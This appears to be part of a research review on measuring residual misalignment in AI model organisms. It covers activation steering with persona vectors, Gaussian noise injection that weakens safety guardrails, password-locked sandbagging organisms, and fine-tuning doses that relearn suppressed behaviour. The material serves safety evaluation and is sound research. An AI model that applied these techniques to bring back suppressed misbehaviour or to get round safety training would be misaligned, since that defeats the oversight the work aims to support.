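Examples and prefills act on a model through the text it reads. Activation steering acts on its internal state. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, which the later layers take as their input. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to this stream:

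h → h + α × s × u

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token, u is the unit-length direction, s sets the scale, and the coefficient α is the dose. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Because α can take any value, experimenters can space doses as finely as they like, which they can't do when the dose is a number of examples. But u already encodes the misbehaviour, so a steered model's bad answers may come more from the vector than from the model.

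### The units of the coefficient

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret on its own because the size of activations varies between layers and models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore gives steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of activations at the steered layer, measured on ordinary prompts. A strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as large as a typical activation.

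Scaling steering coefficients by activation size makes doses easier to describe, but equal doses can still have unequal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used one grid of scaled coefficients at two layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. Typical activation size was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient produced a perturbation about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. The paper attributes the collapse in coherence at layer 24 to this difference.

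Subtracting one model's activations from another's gives a vector with a natural unit. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) averages the difference between a misaligned model's activations and those of its unmodified original over a set of prompts, so a coefficient of 1 is the average shift caused by fine-tuning. Subtracting 1.7 times this shift from the misaligned model's activations substantially reduced its misalignment but didn't eliminate it, so the average shift doesn't account for all of the misalignment.

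Safety training may change the size of a model's activations, so if the experimenter scales α by each model's own activations, the same α may add vectors of different lengths to organisms and controls. It is safer to measure the scale s once, on the clean control, use it for all four models, and report each model's activation size beside the curves.

### Which model supplies the direction

The experimenter can take the steering direction from the clean control, the untreated organism or the safety-trained organism. Taking it from the safety-trained organism biases the comparison towards a leftward shift, as would any probe tuned to the model under test.

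Subtracting the clean control's activations from the untreated organism's gives a vector that contains whatever the bad training changed, including style and subject matter. Steering with this vector can also have a stronger effect than the training did. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, models steered with insecure-code vectors gave fluent harmful answers to requests that the fine-tuned models refused.

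A direction from the clean control avoids both problems, because the experimenter can fix it before any organism exists, but it may miss the direction that the organism uses. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for features, which are interpretable directions in a model's activations, that induce misalignment when added, and then subtracted them from already misaligned models. In Qwen and Gemma 2 models, the features that had induced the most misalignment failed to re-align the misaligned models across domains. A direction can therefore make a clean model misbehave without being the cause of an organism's misbehaviour.

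The main curves should use the clean control's direction and a second set should use the organism's, with the same vector going into all four models each time. An experimenter could choose the layer on the clean control alone, using the method in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which tries multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 on held-out benign prompts. The vectors should also come from equal numbers of examples. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), ten examples are enough to find a direction, but vectors made from a hundred or more tolerate stronger coefficients before coherence collapses, so a vector built from fewer examples would make its model look more fragile.

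### Injecting a persona into a clean model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a preprint by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, shows how strongly steering can affect a model that nobody trained to misbehave. The open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote answers under a neutral instruction. It then read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the author as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the author as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the description of the author. At each of three layers (18, 24 and 30), Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference, which together form the persona subspace, and injected the strongest of them at every token. The dose was a fraction of the typical activation size at that layer.

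Nadaf sampled 700 answers at each of ten doses, and did the same with a random vector of equal length. The table shows the first seven doses.

| Dose | Misaligned, persona vector | Coherent, persona vector | Misaligned, random vector | Coherent, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
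| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on bad financial advice, and the resulting model organism gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The clean model gave misaligned answers more often than this when steered at a dose of 0.30.

The curve is very steep. Between doses of 0.20 and 0.30, the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise by 2.6, which corresponds to a slope of about 6.5 in the four-parameter formula if the floor is 0 and the plateau 100%. At that slope, doubling the dose takes the rate from 10% to 90%, so a grid that doubles the dose at each step, which suits renewed fine-tuning, could miss the whole rise. Small errors in the dose also matter. If safety training had made a model's activations 10% larger and the experimenter scaled the dose in proportion, a rate of 19.8% would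 become about 31% with no change in disposition.

The rates also depend on how the experimenter averages them. Nadaf averaged within each of 83 groups of prompts first and left out answers on subjects close to the training data. Averaging over individual answers and including those subjects raised the rates from 19.8% to 32.3% and from 45.4% to 58.3% on the same 7,000 answers. A difference of that size between two models could come entirely from scoring them differently.

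### What the random vector rules out

The random vector produced no misaligned answers at the five lowest doses, so the vector's direction matters, not only its length. But vectors of equal length did not disrupt the model equally. At a dose of 0.50, 86.9% of answers were still coherent under the random vector, compared with 4.7% under the persona vector. Nadaf also used only one random vector, so the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between random directions.

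Random directions can have effects at high doses. *Genesis Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards refusing harmless requests. A random direction produced refusals on 2 to 3% of prompts at doses up to 10 and 9% at a dose of 12. In another of Nadaf's checks, scored by log-probability margin instead of a judge, the random vector lowered the margin by 28 nats per unit of dose while the persona vector raised it by 78. A sham that looks flat in judged answers may not be flat in log-probabilities, so each outcome measure needs its own sham curve.

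A second sham could use a real direction for an unrelated trait, at a dose that reduces coherence as much as the persona vector does. Matching the loss of coherence would control for disturbance better than matching vector length. These directions may not be harmless either. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* steers models along ordinary behavioural traits to study how this can interfere with safety training.

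### When coherent answers run out

The drop in Nadaf's judged rate after 0.30 comes from the coherence filter, not from the model recovering. At 0.50, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but that figure can't be used as the next point on the curve. It rests on about 33 of 700 answers, and they aren't a random sample, since the questions on which the model stays coherent under such strong steering may be unusual. The usable curve therefore ends at 0.30, where the rate was still climbing, and shows no plateau.

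Loss of coherence can also make a dose-response curve appear to plateau. In *Genesis Steering*, one vector made Llama refuse 81% of harmless requests at a dose of 8, 83% at 10 and 63% at 12. An experimenter who stopped at 10 would conclude that the curve had levelled off just above 80%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 34% to 83% to 99% over the same three doses. A second vector gave refusal rates of 85%, 91% and 74%, with only 2% of answers degenerate at a dose of 8. At a dose of 6, the two vectors had similar refusal rates of 51% and 53%. Two models could likewise misbehave at similar rates at moderate doses and then seem to plateau at different levels because one becomes incoherent at a lower dose.

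Some studies avoid the problem by choosing doses by coherence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of 40 features and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target coherence, searches for the coefficient that produces it, and compares methods at that coherence. The search halves the range of coefficients at each step, so it assumes coherence only falls as the dose rises.

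Models can be compared at equal coherence or at equal dose. Comparing them at equal coherence measures how badly each model can misbehave while still making sense, which is close to what an attacker cares about. But it hides any shift in the curves, because each model gets a different dose. If safety training makes an organism less coherent under steering, for example, the organism would get less steering than the control and could look safer for that reason. The dose-response curves should therefore use equal doses, and the comparison at equal coherence can go beside them.

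### The onset dose as a test of removal

Nadaf next used the injection to test whether an edit to the model's weights had removed the persona or only suppressed it. If the edit had removed the persona, bringing the behaviour back should take a higher dose, and the response to further doses should be weaker. If the edit had only suppressed the persona, the behaviour should return at the old dose.

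Nadaf made the edited model from the same never-fine-tuned Qwen model, not from a misaligned organism, by deleting the persona subspace from six weight matrices, the two in each of layers 18, 24 and 30 that write into the residual stream. Both models then received injections at 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30. Nadaf measured the log-probability margin on 75 questions and defined the onset dose as the smallest dose at which a model's mean margin exceeded its own zero-dose margin by 4 nats. Nadaf had first tried a fixed threshold, at which misaligned answers become as probable as aligned ones, but no model reached it.

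| Model | Injected direction | Slope (nats per unit dose) | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | original | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | original | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | extracted again from the edited model | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Unedited | extracted again from the edited model | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Edited | random | 1.1 | not reached |

The edit did not move the onset, and the edited model's slope was 1.21 times the unedited model's (interval 1.12 to 1.37). When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the direction lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Nadaf concludes from these results that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

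The re-extraction does show that the edit failed to clear the direction from the model's activations. This isn't surprising, because the edit changed only three of the model's 48 layers, and the matrices in the other 45 could still write along the same direction. Nadaf notes that the 97% describes what one can read from the activations and is not evidence that the weights had grown back.

The unchanged onset is much weaker evidence. The injection adds the persona direction straight into the residual stream, so it bypasses the six matrices that the edit changed. The edit also did not change how later layers respond to the direction. An edit of this kind would probably leave the onset unchanged whether or not the model could still produce the direction by itself.

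The choice of reference model is also a problem. The unedited model is a clean control with an onset dose of 0.15. If safety training removed every trace of misalignment from an organism, the organism should behave like a clean control and have the same onset dose. Requiring a higher dose means requiring resistance to the persona, which clean models lack. Nadaf could reply that the persona exists before any bad training, as the preprint's title claims, and that the edit was meant to remove the persona itself. The test would then be fair to the edit, but it would measure a capacity that every copy of the model has and provide little information about a disposition that training added.

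Testing an organism known to lack the disposition would show what an unchanged onset means, and Nadaf has already trained one. Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the resulting model gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% without the deletion and 27.5% when a random subspace was deleted instead. Nadaf switched the deletion off before testing, so one could inject the persona into this model in the usual way. If its onset is also 0.15, then a model that never formed the disposition gives the same result as the supposedly suppressed one, and the onset dose can't be used to distinguish removal from suppression. A test of safety training itself would compare a safety-trained organism with a safety-trained control under the same injection, and a lower onset in the organism would indicate a remaining trace of the disposition.

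### How a trace might look

Because steering adds to the activations, a surviving trace could add a fixed amount to the dose rather than multiply it by a constant factor. If bad training works partly by pushing activations along the persona direction, and a push equal to a dose of 0.05 survives safety training, the organism at any dose would behave like the clean control at a dose 0.05 higher. With Nadaf's judged rates, it would reach 5.6% at 0.15, 19.8% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.25, and it would still show 0.0% at zero dose.

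The dose ratio for this organism falls from 1.33 to 1.25 to 1.20 as the rate rises, although the trace is the same throughout and the difference in dose stays at 0.05. Steering experiments should therefore report the difference as well as the ratio, and use evenly spaced doses instead of doubling them. The spacing must be smaller than the trace one hopes to find. Nadaf's removal test, with doses 0.075 apart, could have missed a shift of 0.05.

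A trace might also lie outside the direction under test. When Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from an already misaligned organism while it was answering, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf can't tell whether the remaining misalignment depends on something outside that subspace or the deletion was too weak. If the first explanation is right, an organism could keep much of its disposition and still match the control's curve for this vector.

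### The limits of the removal test

The removal test didn't involve generated answers. In the injection experiment, the clean model gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time at 0.15, the dose where the margin passes its threshold, so the margin crosses that threshold well before any visible misbehaviour. The slopes are also rough summaries. If the margin had risen in proportion to the dose at 62.9 nats per unit, it would have passed 4 nats by 0.075. It didn't, so the response starts slowly and a straight line fits it poorly. Nadaf doesn't explain why the edited model's slope is steeper. Perhaps the original matrices partly cancelled the injected direction and the edited ones no longer could.

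Nadaf also tested whether a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as expected would bring misalignment back in the edited model without any injection. According to the main text, the margin crossed the onset threshold, but according to the appendix, it rose without reaching it. The trigger result supports no conclusion because it rests on a single measurement at zero dose, and the two accounts of that measurement conflict. All of these experiments come from one preprint and used one model at one size. Nadaf mentions another group's finding that steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, so even whether an intervention raises or lowers misalignment can depend on the method.

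### Noise as a dose without content

Random noise can also serve as the dose, without a steering direction. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added independent Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer and used its standard deviation σ as the dose. The noise raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by up to 27% in most of the open models they tested.

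Noise has an advantage over a persona vector for testing model organisms, because it does not encode misbehaviour. If noise brings out bad medical advice in a safety-trained organism and not in the controls, the advice must have come from the organism. Shahani and Scheutz describe earlier studies that used noise to look for hidden behaviour such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But noise also weakens refusals in ordinary safety-trained models, so a rise in harmful answers does not prove hidden misbehaviour without a safety-trained control.

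Matching noise budgets across models is also hard. Shahani and Scheutz searched separately for each model's usable range, where its behaviour had changed but its answers were still readable. This suits a survey of many models, but a dose ratio requires testing them all on the same grid of noise levels. Qwen2.5 had no usable range, since it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. A model organism that behaved this way would have a flat dose-response curve under noise whether or not it still had the disposition.

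Shahani and Scheutz also conclude that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection against noise. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning Gemma 2B on arithmetic word problems for varying numbers of epochs and examples. The resulting models scored about the same under strong noise. The experiment involved no safety training, so it can't show whether a safety-trained model and its control would converge.

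*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closer to comparing an organism with its control. Its organisms underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The experimenters added random adapters to the weights at increasing strength, both in these organisms and in versions unlocked by the password. They summarised each model by an improvement ratio, which is its best accuracy across noise levels and seeds divided by its average accuracy without noise.

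The ratio of best accuracy with noise to accuracy without it favours models that start low. Suppose the locked model scores 30% without noise and the unlocked one 80%, and luck alone lifts the best run of each by ten points. The ratios are then 1.33 and 1.13, so the locked model seems to have revealed hidden ability even though both gained the same amount by chance. The unlocked model's ratio also cannot exceed 1.25, because accuracy is capped at 100%. Plotting accuracy at every noise level, averaged over seeds, would avoid selecting the luckiest run and would show the ceiling.

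## Fine-tuning steps as the dose

Unlike prompts, prefills and steering vectors, further fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so with enough bad data it will teach even a clean control the misbehaviour. Researchers therefore usually compare relearning speed. They fix a level of the behaviour in advance and count the steps, examples or tokens it takes each model to reach it. On a plot of the two dose-response curves, the difference between the counts is the horizontal distance between the curves at that level, and dividing one count by the other gives the dose ratio.

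### Models that lost a skill and models that never had it

The two models rarely start from the same level, and this inflates the ratio of tokens they need. Suppose a control starts at a score of 0.40, passes 0.50 after 200,000 tokens and reaches 0.60 after 600,000. A model that lost the skill starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.60 after 50,000. The control needs 12 times as many tokens counted from zero dose, but 8 times as many counted from the point where both score 0.50. The second figure excludes the head start, which ordinary testing already reveals, so it measures only the difference in tokens that testing misses.

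Marosi and Antal use the second count. They study skills rather than misalignment, mainly answering a check in chess, and they removed this skill in four ways from models that had it. They trained two groups further with no training signal from positions in check, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. In a third group they used gradient ascent on those positions, and in a fourth they pushed the model's activations there towards a random direction. The controls were never-supervised models, which had the same random seed and amount of training but had never received that signal.

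Marosi and Antal then gave every model the signal and counted how many tokens each needed before it put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check. Starting from the same level, models that had never been supervised needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill, depending on how the skill had been removed.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. For closing rings in molecular string notation, never-supervised models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as the treated models. For subject–verb agreement in web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so they learned faster in at least one comparison. Removal had worked poorly for agreement: the treated models still scored 0.61 to 0.74, while never-supervised models scored about 0.50. Much of the surviving skill was already visible at zero dose, and matching the starting level excluded it from the comparison.

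Restoring only a tenth of the chess signal separated the groups more sharply. Of the models that had once had the skill, 51 of 52 reached the level, compared with 5 of 13 never-supervised models. But 26 of those 52 were already at that level when the signal returned, probably because Marosi and Antal had first run 30 training steps on other positions to restart the optimiser. In a separate test without any signal from positions in check, models that had lost the skill through gradient ascent recovered most of it within 12 steps, while never-supervised models barely improved. Excluding the 26 models that had already recovered, 25 of the remaining 26 reached the level, compared with 5 of 13 never-supervised models.

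The 12-step recovery is effectively a sham dose, since it trains on other chess positions rather than the skill itself. For the gradient-ascent models, it separated the two groups better than the real probe could, because training on the skill eventually teaches it to every model, while training on other positions can only restore a skill the model still has. Experimenters with a misaligned organism should also examine the sham curve. If harmless data raises misbehaviour in the safety-trained organism but not in the safety-trained control, the organism can't have learned the misbehaviour from that data.

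One of the four removal methods, training for another 64 million tokens, has a confound. Those models kept learning chess in general, and their prediction error on other positions was up to 0.12 nats lower than that of the never-supervised models. In the study's other chess experiments, a difference of that size changed the number of tokens needed by a factor of roughly two to four, so it could explain part of this method's advantage. For the other three methods, the difference was at most 0.04 nats.

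A small amount of earlier exposure also reduces the amount of further training a model needs. Chess models that had kept 3% of the signal throughout training needed a quarter as much further training as models that had kept none. A clean control whose pretraining data contained a little of the misbehaviour would similarly need fewer fine-tuning steps, so the dose ratio would understate what the model organism retained.

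### The permuted-rule control

Marosi and Antal also measured how well prepared never-supervised models were to learn the skill at different stages of general training. They expressed a model's progress as the log-odds that an ordinary model, trained with the signal to the same stage, would show on the skill. For each unit by which these log-odds exceeded the target level, the tokens needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in molecular strings.

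The models' own scores were a poor guide to relearning speed. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the progress measure correctly ranked 85% of pairs by how much fine-tuning they needed, while the score before the signal returned correctly ranked 53%, barely better than guessing. At the chess rate, a difference of half a unit of log-odds changes the amount of fine-tuning needed about 3.6-fold. Two models with the same zero-dose rate could therefore show a sizeable dose ratio because one is better overall.

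The permuted-rule control uses an arbitrary rule with scrambled move labels to test whether faster learning is specific to the skill. From a random start, a model takes as long to learn this rule as the real one. After 77 million tokens of general training, a model with 9.7 million parameters needed 1.6 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. The ratio rose to 2.5 after 145 million tokens and 12.7 after 619 million, which shows that the model was becoming better prepared for real chess in particular. Similarly, by the end of its training, a web-text model with 7 billion parameters needed about 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capital cities as the true list, although the two took a similar number from a random start.

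All these models were never-supervised, so the gap between the real and scrambled rules came from preparation, with no earlier learning of the skill. A misaligned organism could show the same gap for the same reason. The scrambled rule is useful only if the experimenter runs it on both the organism and the control:

specific saving = (control's dose for the misbehaviour / organism's dose for it) ÷ (control's dose for the arbitrary rule / organism's dose for it)

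Suppose the control needs 1,000 examples to learn either the misbehaviour or an arbitrary rule, while the safety-trained organism needs 250 for the misbehaviour and 500 for the rule. The plain dose ratio for the misbehaviour is 4, but the organism learns twice as fast in general, so the specific saving is 2. For an organism that gives bad advice, the arbitrary rule could be to end answers on each subject with a fixed but meaningless phrase, adjusted until a clean control needs as many examples to learn the rule as to learn the bad advice.

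### When earlier learning slows relearning

Earlier learning can also produce a rightward shift, where the model that once had the behaviour needs the higher dose. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from a root symbol, which expands in four rounds into 16 tokens. Every symbol has several alternative expansions at each level. Level 4 rules expand the root, and level 1 rules produce the visible tokens. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, which had made up about 50% of their output.

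Luo and colleagues then took copies of the model from many points in the fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and counted the steps until each used the deleted rules 45% of the time. For comparison, they trained the same network from random initialisation. Copies taken soon after the suppression relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 faster than a new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the highest levels. At level 1, the fine-tuned models were slower than the new network at every starting point. A new network learns the level 1 rules within very few steps, while a fine-tuned one must first undo the suppression.

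The relearning dose is therefore roughly the dose that undoes the suppression plus the dose that rebuilds whatever the safety-trained model has lost, while the control only has to build the behaviour. Suppose the safety-trained model has lost nothing and undoing the suppression takes 300 steps. If the control needs 3,000 steps to learn the behaviour, the dose ratio is 10. If the control needs 100, the ratio is one third, and the experimenter sees a rightward shift even though the safety-trained model's disposition is fully intact.

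Emergent misalignment is probably one of the quickly learned behaviours. The control in an organism study is a capable pretrained model, and a few thousand examples of insecure code can be enough to misalign one. When the control learns that quickly, undoing safety training can easily take more steps than teaching the control the behaviour. Luo and colleagues used a randomly initialised model as their control, which learns too slowly for this comparison and so overstates the savings at the higher levels. They also ran the relearning experiment with a single seed.

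At level 1, suppression greatly slowed relearning in Luo's models, while many of the chess models relearned almost at once. The kind of training that removed the behaviour may explain the difference. Some chess models continued training without the signal, and their loss ignored positions in check, so nothing made the right answers less probable. In the grammar, every training sequence used a permitted rule where a deleted one could have appeared, and the deleted rules became steadily less probable. Safety training resembles the grammar in this respect because it replaces bad answers with good ones.

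More safety training should then move the relearning curve further to the right, whether or not it removes anything. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, relearning took longer the more fine-tuning came before it. This slowdown began while a simple classifier could still read the symbols behind the deleted rules from the models' activations, and that information faded only after far more fine-tuning. After the most fine-tuning, a new network learned the rules at levels 1 to 3 faster than the fine-tuned model relearned them, and the fine-tuned model was faster only at the root level.

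A model trained on English and French text gave a similar picture. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. If French text returned before about step 100, the model recovered French at once, but after that it recovered much more slowly. A rightward shift in the relearning curve may thus come from deep suppression or from real loss. The curve alone can't distinguish the two, though reading the activations may help.

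### What counts as a step

Restarting training adds steps with no relevant data. The optimiser used in these experiments keeps running estimates of how large its updates should be, and a saved model often lacks them. Marosi and Antal, in one of their two procedures for chess, used 50 steps to rebuild these estimates before restoring the signal, 20 without changing the weights and 30 at a rising learning rate. One model with 64 million parameters then needed about two steps to acquire the skill, or 0.25% of the tokens it would need from a random start, but about 6% if the 50 steps are included.

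The same constant has a large effect on a dose ratio. If an organism needs 2 steps and a control needs 20, the ratio is 10, but adding 50 warm-up steps to each makes it 70 to 52, or about 1.3. Leaving the warm-up steps out of the count is reasonable only if they have no effect, and in the gradient-ascent models similar steps restored the skill. It is safer to give every model the same warm-up on unrelated data, measure the zero-dose rate before and after it, and report the step counts with and without it.

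Marosi and Antal's other procedure started a 20-step learning-rate warm-up when the signal returned, which causes a different problem. In their molecular models, which also used it, the 13 returns with the greatest head start all reached the target after 14 to 20 steps, regardless of model size. The learning rate was still rising during those steps, so the warm-up schedule probably determined how many steps they took.

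The amount of training per step also varies. The table gives results for one 9.7-million-parameter chess model, which Marosi and Antal retrained with different batch sizes.

| Sequences per step | Steps to the target level | Tokens to the target level | Share of the tokens needed from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 945 | 31 million | 48% |
| 64 | 216 | 28 million | 24% |
| 256 | 84 | 44 million | 11% |

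The number of steps varies 11-fold but the number of tokens only 1.6-fold, so tokens or examples are the better unit of dose. The last column varies fourfold because large batches waste far more data when training from scratch. A study that reports relearning as a share of the original training can therefore make the same model look easy or hard to retrain, depending on the batch size it uses.

Converting step counts between learning rates is no more reliable. Luo and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to suppress deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the curves for three learning rates coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by learning rate. But in the chess experiments, cutting the learning rate to a third raised the steps needed by a factor of only 1.4 to 2 with 64 sequences per step. With 16 sequences per step, the same cut reduced the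 steps needed for five of the nine saved models tested. So 1,000 steps at one learning rate can't be assumed to equal 3,000 at a third of it. Matching probe budgets also requires training the same parts of the network. When Marosi and Antal trained only small adapters or a single upper layer of the chess models, the models needed 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens to acquire the skill.

### A grid too coarse to rank the models

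In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) give an example of relearning that is too fast for the grid of step counts. They trained a transformer with about 810,000 parameters to recite a short secret, edited different parts of its weights to make it stop, and then trained it on the secret again. They counted the steps until the model again gave the secret a probability above 90%.

| Part of the weights edited | Steps to recovery |
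|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices (part of the attention layers) | 1 |
| Feedforward layers | 3 |
| Value matrices and feedforward layers | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

By step count, the model with edited value matrices recovered the secret faster than the unedited model, which had never lost it. The unedited model gave the secret a probability close to 1 before any relearning, so its count should have been 0, but it was 2. Perhaps the first updates disturbed the model, or perhaps the count starts later than one would expect. Either way, a measure that is off by 2 steps cannot rank models that score 1, 2 and 3.

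Even a correct step count leaves a wide margin of error, as with any onset dose. If one model recovers at step 2 and another at step 3, the true dose ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 3. Testing more than once per step can't narrow this range, because a model has no state between two updates. The experimenter has to make each step smaller, by cutting the batch size or learning rate for every model until the fastest needs at least ten steps or so. Marosi and Antal had the same problem with the game Othello, where 46 of 53 runs reached the target within five steps, and they left it out of their fits.

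Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed. That doesn't follow, because their comparison lacks a model that never memorised the secret. Such a model, if small, may need only a few steps to learn one short string, and the edited models might be no faster. Their second test did include such a control, a randomly initialised network, and trained the models for 50 steps on background text without the secret. The edited model's probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3%, and the control's stayed below 1.6%. Unlike the chess models after gradient ascent, this edited model didn't recover after a sham dose.

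Noise near the threshold can also change the count. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for capital cities to a 7-billion-parameter model, one run first scored above the target after 3% of the tokens needed from a random start, but its curve smoothed over five evaluations crossed the target only after 11%. In another run, requiring three consecutive evaluations above the target moved the crossing from 15% to 23%. Experimenters should fix the rule for what counts as a crossing in advance and apply it to both the organism and the control.

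### Filtered models under renewed fine-tuning

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data gives a model that never learned it, much like a clean control. Two studies seem to disagree about how well such models resist adversarial fine-tuning. According to Marosi and Antal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), who filtered out a medical domain, found that adversarial fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens restored the performance of an unfiltered model, and that larger models needed a smaller share.

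The disagreement may come partly from how dose is measured. The 300 million tokens equalled only 0.055% of the pretraining tokens of O'Brien and colleagues' models. In Marosi and Antal's own experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on little of the programming language Rust closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary text. That is a thirtieth of the dose that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, but 0.24% of that model's pretraining tokens, a share about four times as large. Which model looks more resistant depends on whether one counts tokens or their share of pretraining. An organism and a control of the same origin have had the same pretraining, so their dose ratio is the same either way.

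The Rust model's dose can be stated in two further ways. The 9.4 million tokens were 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. But the filter had let through 3% of the Rust text, and counting what the filtered model had already read raises the figure to 28%. Researchers face the same choice in an organism study when some misbehaviour survives in the control's training data.

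The dose needed also depends on the choice of outcome. Marosi and Antal also asked the models to write Rust functions and checked whether the code compiled. When training returned to unfiltered text, the filtered model's code compiled 18% of the time and the unfiltered model's 45%. The filtered model reached only 20% after 126 million further tokens and 28.5% after 252 million, which was still less than half of the gap. Closing half of the gap therefore took more than 25 times as many tokens for working code as for predicting single terms. Relearning curves for misalignment could differ in the same way between the log-probability of a fixed bad answer and the rate of bad answers in samples, so both measures are worth reporting, with a dose ratio for each.

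### Which data brings the content back

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned material even when the training data doesn't contain it. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that data on a topic closer to the unlearned content brings back more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in that comparison. BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets gave the model more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In models that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, meaningless placeholder text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

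Yoon and colleagues then compared the effects of the topic and the form of the relearning questions. They took a model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of those authors, then tested it by asking for their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same wording as the test questions but asked for the full names of different authors. The second set brought the forgotten names back more often under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, it restored names within a few updates, while the first set restored none.

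This result means that organism studies need to account for the format of the fine-tuning data. If the bad training used short questions with confident answers, harmless data in that format may revive the misbehaviour even when harmless prose does not. Experimenters should compare data that shows the misbehaviour with at least two kinds of harmless data, one that copies the format of the original bad examples and one that doesn't, using the same number of tokens and updates for each.

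Controls matter more when testing for misbehaviour than for facts. A model that never read about an invented author will almost never produce the right name, so producing it is evidence of memory. But a clean control can give bad advice without having learned to, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safety training in models with no bad history. Taking the best result over all steps, as Yoon and colleagues do, also favours lucky results, and so does tuning probes separately. The control's best result has the same bias only if the experimenter evaluates the control as often and with as many answers.

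Yoon and colleagues also report that material is harder to recover after unlearning if it was first paraphrased in varied ways. A safety-trained organism could therefore relearn quickly because its safety training covered only one style of question. We can't detect this with the safety-trained control, which had the same narrow training but no misbehaviour to recover. Training a second organism on safety data with varied wording, then probing it with the same data as the first, would show how much of the leftward shift came from the narrow wording.

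## The area between curves and convergence at high doses

Counting the examples a model needs to relearn a behaviour works only if the model relearns it. Some safety-trained organisms never reach the control's rate of misbehaviour, so there is no dose ratio to report. An experimenter can still calculate the area between the curves, which uses the rates at every tested dose instead of the dose at one chosen rate.

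### An average gap in percentage points

Let d_1 to d_m be the tested doses and g_i the safety-trained organism's rate minus the control's at dose d_i. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and dividing by the dose range turns the area into an average gap:

area = Σ [(g_i + g_(i+1)) / 2 × (d_(i+1) − d_i)] / (d_m − d_1)

An area of +5 means that the organism misbehaved 5 percentage points more often than the control, averaged over the range. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the same formula to summarise single curves of attack success against attack strength. Applying it to each model's curve and subtracting the control's result from the organism's also gives the area between the curves.

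*Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* describes the area as an average of a drug's potency and its maximum effect. For model organisms, it likewise combines a leftward shift and a higher plateau in one number. The invented control from the first section has a floor of 2%, a plateau of 42%, a midpoint of 1,000 examples and a slope of 1. One hypothetical organism has a fourfold leftward shift (midpoint 250), and another has the control's midpoint and a plateau of 49.7%. The table gives the area between each organism's exact curve and the control's.

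| Range and axis | Fourfold leftward shift | Higher plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 examples, linear | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
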